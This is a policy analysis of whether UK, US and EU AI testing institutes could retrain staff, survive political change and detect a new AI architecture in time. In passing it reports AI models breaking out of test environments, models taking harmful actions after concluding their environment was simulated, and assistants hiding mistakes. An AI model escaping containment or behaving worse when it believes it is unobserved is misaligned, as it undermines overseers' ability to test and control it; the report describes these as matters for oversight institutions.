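The case for keeping the old reports is that many failures have causes outside the model. All four break-ins in Anthropic's September report happened in tests from the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the test to the internet. The same mistake would be dangerous with any capable system. A robot developer could read that report and decide to check that the laboratory door locks. In a study of MAUDE that Babic and colleagues discuss, Correia and colleagues likewise found that user errors and the way people applied the devices were particularly likely to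 cause harm.

Frequencies are much less likely to carry over. The expected number of incidents is roughly

opportunities × chance of an unwanted action × chance that nothing stops it

In the Philadelphia case, the opportunities were the web forms Claude came across, the unwanted action was submitting false information, and the spam folder stopped it. After a change of architecture, a developer could still estimate how many opportunities a new system would have. The chance of an unwanted action would be unknown, because it depends on how the system learned to behave. The chance of stopping the action might also change, since a spam filter can't block a fire alarm.

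Old reports can also mislead investigators about causes. When Anthropic simulated one break-in, it found that newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. That is a valuable clue about language models, but an investigator who had seen it several times might look for the same explanation when a robot had misjudged a distance.

Treating the absence of a failure as reassurance would be an even worse mistake. If a system completes *n* independent test runs without an injury, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its injury rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs, that limit is one in a thousand. The calculation applies only to the system tested, under similar conditions, so the count restarts at zero for a new architecture, however long its predecessors' record. It would also restart for the continual learner after any large change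 in its behaviour.

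## How much of government staff's expertise is specific to language models?

After a change of architecture, most of the people who would have to build new tests and examine unfamiliar systems would already be working in government. Their success would depend on how much of their expertise is specific to language models and how quickly they could learn what they needed to know about the new systems.

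### Who works at the three institutions

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, who come from companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported that it had dozens of researchers.

The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people in total. About 40 contract staff will join them during 2027 if the budget allows, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Transformer's *Hiring struggles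 are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has found hiring difficult, although it recruited 27 technology specialists in two early rounds.

The American institute, CAISSI, is much smaller. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six small teams, which include software engineers, AI researchers, measurement scientists and experts in cyber and biological security. On September 30, 2026, none of the six was hiring. ABC News reported in November that the institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that staff had left. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million, counting part of a loan from another federal fund.

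IFP's cost model uses a figure of about $350,000 a year per employee, then adds 10% for other overheads and 18% on top of that for contracts and computing. On these assumptions, $10 million pays for roughly 22 people and $15 million for roughly 33.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical | Perhaps 20 to 35, judging by its budget | More than 140, over 40 of them in AI safety |
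| Advertised technical pay | £65,000 to £145,000 | $120,579 to $195,200 | EU scale for contract staff |
| Who can apply | People of any nationality, for some posts | US citizens | EU citizens |
| Hiring | Inviting expressions of interest in November 2026 | None in September 2026 | About 40 posts in 2027 |

The British pay bands come from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for its cyber team. Almost half of the top salary is a "technical allowance" added to civil service pay. A policy post in the institute's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* notice pays only £44,620 to £52,090. The technical posts are exempt from the usual pay framework because they need expertise in AI safety, robustness and "advanced AI architectures", a justification that would apply equally to a roboticist.

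The American figures come from NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 notice for a research scientist. IFP thinks senior researchers would need to be paid more than the top of that range. In 2025 Anthropic advertised American research jobs at $300,000 or more, not counting shares.

### What do the job notices ask for?

Eight job notices and profiles give a small sample of the skills these institutions want. Three are from the UK's AI Security Institute: *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, and *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* for the Model Transparency team. Three are from NIST in the United States and are no longer open: a cyber notice and notices for the Frontier Assessment and Applied Systems teams. The other two are profiles for technology specialists and legal officers in the EU call.

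The table counts each required skill once, under the subject it mainly concerns. It leaves out degrees, security clearances, motivation and teamwork. Where a job notice offers two grades, the table uses the junior one. Skills that are hard to place between language models and general machine learning are counted under language models.

| Notice | Language models | General machine learning, software and research | Knowledge of a harm | Government practice |
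|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: virologist | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| UK: biological models | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| UK: model transparency | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| US: cyber | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| US: frontier assessment | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| US: applied systems | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EU: technology specialist | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| EU: legal officer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total (share of 39)** | **5 (13%)** | **17 (44%)** | **8 (21%)** | **9 (23%)** |

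The share specific to language models stays low under other ways of counting. Another reader would sort some of these differently, but even if everything in the transparency notice counted as specific to language models, the share would be about a quarter. The EU's ten technical profiles are alternatives, so a candidate needs only one. Without those profiles, the share is 3 out of 29.

The notices for experts on particular harms depend least on the architecture. The virologist must know enough about AI to argue with a machine-learning researcher but doesn't need to be one. The American cyber notice requires a year of specialised experience in offensive hacking and none in machine learning. The biological-models post already covers systems other than chatbots, such as models that design proteins. However, none of the eight notices asks for experience with robots, which testers of the non-language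 agent would need most.

Job notices also leave out what staff learn after they are hired, and evaluators learn much of the skill of drawing out a language model's abilities on the job. The true share of expertise tied to language models is therefore probably higher than 13%, perhaps much higher in a team like Model Transparency.

### How far do skills move, and how fast do they age?

Economists have measured how much of a worker's skill survives a change of job. In *How General Is Human Capital?* (2010), Christina Gathmann and Uta Schönberg described 64 German occupations by the share of workers who performed each of 19 tasks. If *q* is the share performing a task in one occupation and *r* the share in another, then, adding up over all the tasks,

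similarity = Σ*qr* / √(Σ*q*² × Σ*r*²)

and the distance between the occupations is 1 minus the similarity. Two jobs that each consist of five equally common tasks, four of them shared, are 0.2 apart.

Gathmann and Schönberg followed workers through social security records from 1975 to 2001. Workers who changed occupation tended to move to one with similar tasks, and more so as they gained experience. Their previous wages also predicted their new wages better when the tasks were similar. Skill at particular tasks accounted for up to 52% of overall wage growth, so workers kept a good deal of their skill when they moved to an occupation with similar tasks.

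If the low-compute learner reads and writes, testing it would be almost the same job as testing a language model. Testers of the continual learner would add some new tasks, such as managing saved copies and measuring how fast it learns. Switching to the non-language agent would be the biggest change. Testers would still use experimental design, statistics and their judgement of harm, but they would work with simulators and machinery instead of writing prompts and reading transcripts. The German results suggest that experienced staff would be the least inclined to make that move. But most of the workers in the study chose when and where to move, so the study is weaker evidence about people whose field changes around them.

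*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), by David Deming and Kadeem Noray, uses online job adverts from 2007 and 2019 to measure how much the skills required in each occupation changed. For each occupation, they calculated the change in the share of adverts that asked for each skill, then added up the absolute changes. Technical occupations changed especially fast. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering started with a large earnings advantage, but it shrank quickly, and many left the fastest-changing occupations as they gained experience.

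A 2018 version of the study found that the earnings advantage fell by more than half in the first decade of work, or about 7% a year if the decline is steady. It found no such pattern for biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. Earnings are an indirect measure of skill, and graduates in other subjects were also catching up, so the decline doesn't show that engineers forget half of what they know. Still, the difference between subjects is a reason for an institute to keep some physicists and biologists among its engineers. The study measured ordinary change over a decade, whereas a new architecture could make particular skills obsolete much faster.

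### What happened to earlier AI researchers?

Neural networks displaced older methods in computer vision within a few years, and large language models later did the same in much of language processing. Publications and contest results from the time record part of what researchers did, and interviews add what they remember.

Computer vision has the clearest record, because teams competed every year to label photographs in the ImageNet challenge. In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best team. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015), the organisers' own account, the vast majority of entries in 2013 used neural networks. Many of the 2013 teams were new, so the shift reflects new entrants as well as researchers who retrained.

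Some of the same people did switch. In 2013 Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford published an improvement to Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising an image. In 2014 Simonyan and Zisserman came second in the classification contest with a neural network that became one of the most widely used in the field. They were exceptionally good researchers, so the average researcher would probably take longer to switch.

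An earlier shift in language processing, from hand-written rules to statistics, was slower. In *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (2012), Ashton Anderson, Dan McFarland and Dan Jurafsky tracked authors across topics in the field's main archive from 1980 to 2008. They found that the field did not settle into its modern pattern until 2002. Shared tests that the US government sponsored between 1989 and 1994 had brought in new researchers and linked the older topics to the statistical ones.

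Outsiders moved into research on large language models quickly. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (2024), Rajiv Movva and colleagues analysed almost 17,000 papers and found that half of all first authors in 2023 were newcomers from other parts of computer science. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so many of them probably learned enough to publish within about a year. But testing a model for dangerous abilities takes skill that publishing on language models doesn't require, and publication records miss people who tried to retrain and gave up.

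Researchers' recollections are less cheerful. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 of them for its oral history *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field* (2025). Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania has described having a career crisis when he first used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. He remained a prominent language researcher, so the crisis evidently didn't stop him from adapting. Such interviews help explain why people hesitated, but they can't establish how many did or for how long, because people's memories change once they know which method won.

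### Months for generalists, years for experts?

The optimistic view is that able generalists can retrain within months. The 2013 ImageNet entries and the newcomers of 2023 support this, as does the fact that few of the skills in the job notices are specific to language models. UK AISI's transparency notice lists a programme such as MATS, which trains people in AI safety research for roughly three months, as a useful sign in a candidate.

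But these people could read about the new method, because Krizhevsky and his colleagues published a paper and released their code. Anybody with a suitable graphics card could repeat the work. The small company behind the low-compute learner might publish nothing, since its algorithm would be its main asset. Government staff, however able, couldn't start retraining until they had access to the system.

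The pessimistic claim is that experts in an old method are slow to take a new one seriously. Months before the 2012 ImageNet result, Yann LeCun withdrew a neural-network paper from the leading computer vision conference and complained that the reviewers didn't understand the approach. LeCun had an obvious stake, but the ImageNet result soon supported him. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. The survey predates ChatGPT, so hindsight can't have affected the answers. But it is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it looks, because the statement was extreme and many sceptics were already using language models in their work.

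Established experts can also discourage others from entering their field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 leading life scientists who died during their careers. After a scientist's death, researchers who hadn't worked with them published about 8% more in the scientist's field, and those papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The study didn't measure how fast individuals can learn, but it is a reason for an institute not to let its most senior language-model specialists decide alone which new systems deserve attention.

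Both claims are partly right, because the time people take to start learning a new method is separate from the time they then need to learn it. Vision researchers learned neural networks within a year or so of seeing them win on a test that everyone accepted, though many had ignored them for years before that. A reasonable guess is that staff with general machine-learning skills would need a few months to become useful on the continual learner or the low-compute learner, and a year or more, with help from roboticists, on the non-language agent. The time before they start is harder to estimate, and better retraining wouldn't shorten it.

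Managers would also have to give staff time to learn. UK AISI offers its staff five days a year for learning and development, which helps them keep up but isn't enough to learn a new field, so retraining would take time away from testing existing models. In its budget for CAISSI, IFP assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. That looks optimistic given how quickly OpenAI's models beat Zero Energy.

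### Departures and AI assistants

Today's expertise matters less if staff leave before the architecture changes. If a fifth of a team leaves each year, about half of it remains after three years and a third after five. The real rate could be higher or lower, but the contracts are short. The EU's new posts start with one year and can last at most six, and the American notices allow extensions of up to four years. If the change came five or more years from now, an institute would depend mainly on people it hasn't hired yet.

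Turnover gives institutes a chance to change their mix of skills without asking anyone to retrain. But it could also worsen a shortage of experts just after a shift, because companies would want to hire the government staff who first learned about the new system. Higher pay would only partly help, because some posts also have security requirements. The American cyber post requires a current top-secret clearance, and the British virologist must pass vetting that typically requires around ten years of residence in the country. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes how such rules can keep foreign experts from sharing technical knowledge in classified settings. If the only experts on a new design were a few dozen people at a foreign company, an institute might be unable to use them in the classified work where it needed them most.

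AI systems already do part of the testing work. The transparency notice requires applicants to be able to build and supervise AI agents while checking the quality of their work, and one of the team's projects is to build agents that audit other models. Agents could write much of the code for a robot simulator or go through thousands of recordings, so a small team could rebuild its tools faster than you would expect from its size. They would be less help with the new architecture if its developer had kept it secret, because their training data would contain nothing about it. People would still have to decide which harms to test for and whether to believe a result.

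Some knowledge of language models would stay useful even after they stopped being the main source of risk. For example, testers who used a language-model assistant to help test a robot would still need to know how the assistant makes mistakes or hides them.

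## Have the institutes survived changes of government and mandate?

Government staff can retrain for a new architecture only if their institution still exists when that architecture arrives. The British and American institutes are both three years old. Since they were founded, voters have removed the governments that created them, and the new governments have renamed the British institute once and the American one twice. A new name does little harm by itself, so the damage depends on whether the mandate, money, people, legal basis or independence changed along with it.

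### Five renamings in two years

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the British institute, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. On February 14, 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. He added a team to work with the interior ministry on criminal uses of AI, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also said its work wouldn't change, which was largely true of its tests for cyberattack and weapons risks.

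The American institute changed more sharply. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order that gave it much of its work, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. On June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that it would stay inside NIST and keep writing guidance, testing models and making voluntary agreements with developers. It also took on the diplomatic job of arguing against foreign rules that burden American technology. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

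Two allied bodies also dropped "safety" from their names. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that would suit work on robots as well as chatbots. NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations it set up in 2024 to help with the institute's research. In 2026 NIST described the consortium's focus as AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

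CAISI then lost two directors between April and July 2026. The Commerce Department hired the first in April and fired him within days. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to a Reuters story carried by TechNews. Since then the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director.

The American centre's third name came from a change in vocabulary across the federal government. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Mills's *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (2026) identifies as Executive Order 14434. It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for the switch and leaves existing documents unchanged. By September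 30, NIST had retitled its web page on artificial intelligence. By October 12, about two weeks after the order, Reuters was calling the centre by its present name, CAISSI. The renaming didn't require amending a statute because Congress had never put the centre into law.

### Does "super intelligence" change what the centre covers?

For now, the "superintelligence" rebrand doesn't change which systems are covered. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which points to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans have set. All three test systems fit both this definition and the EU's similar definition of an AI system.

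The definition might not stay that broad. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence, due on November 28. The word ordinarily means an intellect beyond the best human minds, and a statute that adopted this meaning could leave out dangerous systems that were less than superhuman. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, was mocking the order rather than drafting a law when he said that Congress would keep the term for "a frontier large language model" at or near superhuman level. A definition like that would exclude the non-language agent however capable it became, and would replace wording that currently covers every architecture.

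The federal government has used the new term inconsistently. Giella found a State Department web page that calls a programme its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then says "AI" four times further down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The inconsistency is harmless as long as both terms have the same legal definition.

### Who do the American staff answer to?

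The changes in reporting lines during 2026 matter more than the vocabulary. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, around the time the centre lost its first director of the year, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage it. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

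On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former officials who wanted to stay anonymous to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

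The table shows what changed at each of the two institutes. The network and the consortium have less of their own to lose because their members supply most of their people.

| | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 | US, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Safety" became "Security" | "Safety" went; "Standards" and "Innovation" came in | "AI" became "Super Intelligence" |
| Mandate | Security testing stayed, crime came in, bias went | Security testing stayed; opposing foreign regulation came in | Almost unchanged |
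| Budget | No cut | Still about $10 million a year | Still about $10 million a year |
| Staff | Grew afterwards | First director had already left | No permanent director; other departures |
| Statutory basis | None before or after | None before or after | None before or after |
| Independence | Part of a ministry, as before | Part of NIST, as before | Formally the same, with informal reporting to the White House |

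### How much of the work continued?

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming the 2025 change as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Much of what has happened since supports him. The British and American institutes tested a model together before its release in 2024, when both had "safety" in their names, and were still working together in 2026 under their new ones. The American agreements with developers also outlasted the 2025 renaming, and more companies joined. However, CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the new versions of the older agreements had to fit Lutnick's directives, so the political change did affect their terms.

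The centre's current list of tasks, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is nearly the same as Lutnick's list from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre has also resumed some publishing. In August, Congress began asking why its reports on models had stopped. On November 24, the centre issued a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. The draft is only slight evidence that the centre is free to publish what it finds, because guidance on testing is less sensitive than a verdict on a particular company's model.

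On a pessimistic reading, the institutes kept testing but lost nearly all their other work. In Britain, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. In the United States, Kelly's early plans included watermarking (marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it), which is not on the present list of tasks. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent consortium members a new agreement without the earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias" instead.

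A March 27 presentation by NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI: AI adoption across the American economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Testing for dangerous abilities could come under secure deployment, but it isn't listed separately.

The loss in Britain was smaller than the announcement suggested. In December 2025 *Science* published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the institute. The researchers had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with language models and measured how far the conversations changed their opinions. This research on a wide social harm came out ten months after the renaming, although much of the work must have started earlier.

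The narrower mandates make it harder to prepare for a change of architecture. The American centre is supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That wording leaves room for other risks, but nobody can demonstrate the risks of a new kind of system until somebody has built it and worked out how to test it. An official who wanted $2 million for a robot simulator would have to argue that a danger was demonstrable before having the equipment to demonstrate it. A permanent director could make that argument over several budgets, but an acting director who also runs NIST has little time to do so.

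The White House connection could help or hurt. If a small company turned up with the low-compute learner, officials close to Kratsios could probably bring in other agencies within days. But those officials could also come under pressure to play down a bad result if the company was important to competition with China.

### Institutes in other countries

South Korea's AI Safety Institute faced a harder political test than Britain's. It opened on November 27, 2024, six days before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the opposing party won the election in June. Lee's government kept the institute. Unlike its British and American counterparts, the institute has a basis in law. The National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2024, during the crisis, and one article authorizes the science minister to run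 a safety institute. The law took effect in January 2026.

The institutes in Canada and Japan have had milder tests, because the same party went on leading the government each time the prime minister changed. Canada announced its institute in November 2024 as part of a C$50 million programme over five years, and Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister four months later. Japan founded its institute in February 2024 and changed prime minister that October and again a year later. Both institutes kept "safety" in their names, but the new prime ministers had little reason to disown them.

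### How long do government agencies last?

The institutes' three-year record is too short to say much about the next ten years, but political scientists have studied government organisations over longer periods. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) traced 175 organisations that existed within American federal departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85%, still existed in 1973. Kaufman counted an organisation as surviving even if its name, leaders or mission had changed, so he would have included CAISI.

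Kaufman's method missed every organisation created after 1923 and closed before 1973. David Lewis corrected for this in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) and got a very different result. By 1997, governments had terminated 62% of the agencies created since 1946. Political turnover was one of the main causes, because an agency was in more danger once its opponents gained power.

A rough calculation shows how far apart these results are. If an agency faces the same risk *h* of closure every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is

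(1 − *h*)^*t*

Kaufman's figures imply a risk of closure of about 0.3% a year, or a 97% chance of surviving a decade. If governments created Lewis's agencies at a steady pace, his figure implies a risk of about 4.6% a year, or about a 62% chance of surviving a decade. Lewis's agencies are the better comparison for young institutes because Kaufman started with organisations that had already survived until 1923.

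However, the risk changes as an agency ages. Daniel Carpenter and Lewis found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that it rises at first, peaks around five years after the agency's creation, and then falls. Their explanation is that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is any good, and then give up on some. Both institutes date from November 2023, so their fifth year ends in November 2028, the month of the next American presidential election.

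Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) found that agencies lasted longer when they had some insulation from the president, such as a place outside the main departments or board members whose fixed terms outlast an administration. Neither institute has these protections.

British evidence gives less reason to hope that good work will save an institute. *The Politics of Agency Death* (2016), by Oliver James and colleagues, tracks the UK's executive agencies, semi-separate bodies that carry out government services, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created. Meeting performance targets made no detectable difference, while agencies that depended less on government budgets were somewhat less likely to be closed. The AI Security Institute depends on its ministry's money and is part of the ministry rather than an executive agency,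 so a minister could close it with even less formality.

These studies count closures, but an institute can fail without closing. All of them would count a centre as surviving if it still had a name, a web page and twenty demoralised staff.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The United States closed a respected body that explained new technology to politicians, the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress had created it by law in 1972 to advise its members. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, governed it. By the mid-1990s it had a budget of about $22 million and some 140 permanent staff, who brought in outside experts for each study. It published around 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

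Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, promising to cut spending, starting with Congress itself. They ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in September 1995. Opponents said that it duplicated other agencies and was too slow, since a major study could take two years. Some conservatives also resented its sceptical work on missile defence. Its defenders answered that the savings were trivial. Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the office had protected itself for years by staying neutral between the parties. Its neutrality made it few enemies, but also meant that no group of members needed the office enough to fight for it.

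The reports are still available online, but the staff scattered, and Congress lost their experience in assembling a panel on an unfamiliar technology and getting a balanced report out of it. Congressional auditors at the General Accounting Office began to rebuild some of this with a trial assessment in 2002, and set up a dedicated science and technology team in January 2019. The trial showed that auditors could start again quite quickly once Congress asked, so the 23-year gap mostly reflects a lack of political interest. It is hard to prove that Congress made worse decisions in between, but it couldn't have counted on experienced assessors if a new technology had surprised it in 1998, for example.

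The office had a statute, a bipartisan board and more than twice CAISSI's budget, even before adjusting for inflation. Congress never repealed the statute, so the office still exists in law, but it has no money or staff. A legal basis makes an institution harder for a president or minister to abolish, but legislators can still cut its funding.

### Attempts to put the American centre into law

Members of Congress have tried since 2024 to establish the centre in law. That July, the Senate Commerce Committee approved Maria Cantwell and Todd Young's Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorised the AI Safety Institute. In September, the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have set up a similar centre. More than 60 companies and other organisations urged Congress to pass a law before the end of the year. Neither bill reached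 a final vote, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, just before Trump returned to office.

The most recent text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (June 22, 2026), would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. The table-of-contents entry at the end of the text still uses the 2025 name. The bill had not become law by November 2026, and the centre was still running on executive authority.

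Parts of the bill would help with the problems that a new architecture would cause. It would authorise $20 million a year, enough for about 44 people on the Institute for Progress's assumptions, compared with about 22 now. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them up to the Vice President's salary, which would narrow the pay gap with companies. The Secretary of Commerce would have to appoint a director within three months.

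The bill also leaves officials to define a "covered artificial intelligence system". They would have 180 days to publish a definition, based on the characteristics and capabilities that matter for national or economic security, and the director could update it later. The bill sets no compute threshold, and its definition of an AI model refers to "outputs or behaviors", so it wouldn't exclude a robot controller. Officials could therefore extend the centre's work to any of the three test systems without going back to Congress.

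But the centre would gain no power to compel anyone, so testing would remain voluntary. The director could decide whether to publish an evaluation. No American government, federal or state, could use what a company had told the centre to regulate the related activity. If the low-compute learner's developer volunteered evidence that its system was dangerous, California couldn't use it to regulate the system. The rule is presumably meant to encourage secretive companies to cooperate, and it might, but officials who learned of a serious danger could do little beyond trying to persuade the company.

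Nothing in the bill would stop the White House from directing the centre informally. The bill would give the director a formal right to take part in White House discussions on AI policy and to send assessments straight to the National Security Council, but not a fixed term or any protection from being fired.

The section establishing the centre would also expire five years after enactment. The rule of thumb that Scott Alexander applied to the transformer gives a 5/14 chance, or about 36%, of an equally revolutionary successor within five years. On that estimate, Congress would more likely than not have to renew the centre before the shift it might be needed for.

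## Could a government notice a new paradigm before it becomes dangerous?

An institute can have a secure budget and well-trained staff and still spend its time on the wrong systems, because nobody has told it about the right ones. The time it has to prepare is

warning time = *D* − *N*

where *D* is the number of months from the key technical result until somebody has a dangerous system based on it, and *N* is the number of months from the same result until officials notice. Zero Energy took experts five months to build, so even a team with experience and suitable software needs a warning time of about that long for one new test.

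### Who watches for what?

A company that builds a new kind of AI needs ideas, people, money and chips, and a government can detect the work through any of these. The table lists the main signals and the official bodies best placed to see them.

| Signal | Who watches it | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which searches publications for emerging topics; intelligence agencies | Anything unpublished |
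| Hiring | Nobody systematically | Most of it |
| Funding | Company registers and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | What the money is for |
| Chip purchases | The US Commerce Department, for exports | Most domestic purchases and rentals |
| Demonstrations | UK AISI, CAISSI and the EU's AI Office | Systems that a developer shows to nobody |
| Incidents | The AI Office, California's emergency office, the OECD | Harm that nobody notices or has to report |

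Most of these bodies collect the information for other purposes. The SEC uses it to protect investors, and the Commerce Department uses it to keep advanced chips away from rival countries, so neither routinely asks what a company is trying to invent.

An official monitor has picked up at least one warning about a different kind of AI. The OECD's *Researchers Warn of Risks from Evolvable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that researchers in Hungary and Belgium expect AI systems to emerge that evolve by themselves and might escape human control. But the monitor works from news reports, so journalists had already published the warning.

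### The EU's qualified alerts

The AI Act explicitly gives a scientific panel the job of raising the alarm, which it can do by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to the panel for renewable two-year terms. They also advise the AI Office on classifying and testing general-purpose AI models.

Under the European Union's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the AI Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then use its investigative powers, but it doesn't have to. Under the European Union's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the members (31 of the 60) must agree to the alert, and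 the panel sends it through a secure interface.

Each alert must also name a point of contact at the model's provider. Alerts can therefore cover a finished model with a known provider. If a panel member tried the low-compute learner and found it remarkably capable, the panel could alert the AI Office even though the developer had used only 10^24 FLOP. But the panel couldn't issue a qualified alert about a worrying algorithm that nobody had yet turned into a general-purpose model, or about a rumoured system at an unidentified company. For the non-language agent, 31 experts would also have to accept that it was a general-purpose AI model.

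The AI Act's scientific panel can still raise the subject of a new paradigm informally. On November 23, 2026, the AI Office invited members to suggest topics for future work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel's first areas of work are evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, weapons risks, and loss of control. None covers new ways of building AI, although a special meeting in October discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

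That meeting followed the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the panel has since contributed questions to the requests the AI Office sent both companies. Experts can evidently help once an incident is public. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If it doesn't, the AI Office would have trouble following up an alert about a new system that had never left its developer's laboratory.

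### Trend reports and the systems they leave out

Britain relies more on measurement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together two years of tests on more than 30 systems. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

A curve like this could help to reveal a new paradigm. If a model from an unknown company performed as well as the trend predicted for two years later, testers would have good reason to ask how it worked. But somebody would have to give them the model first. The institute also says that the report "should not be read as a forecast" and that it primarily evaluates large language models, so the non-language agent would not appear on any of its curves.

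The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work with the AI Security Institute to monitor developments. Those agencies could see classified evidence that academics can't, but the factsheet doesn't describe a procedure for looking beyond language models.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU's AI Office gave its advisory forum a review of technological developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. A regular review like that would be a natural place to check for changes outside language models.

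### Can software find the important papers?

American intelligence agencies have tried to detect new technology automatically. In 2011 their research agency, IARPA, launched FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition). Research teams wrote software to scan scientific papers and patents in several languages and predict which technical ideas would become prominent within a few years. IARPA also funded SciCast, a public forecasting site for science and technology that closed in 2015, where forecasters could only answer questions that somebody had thought to ask.

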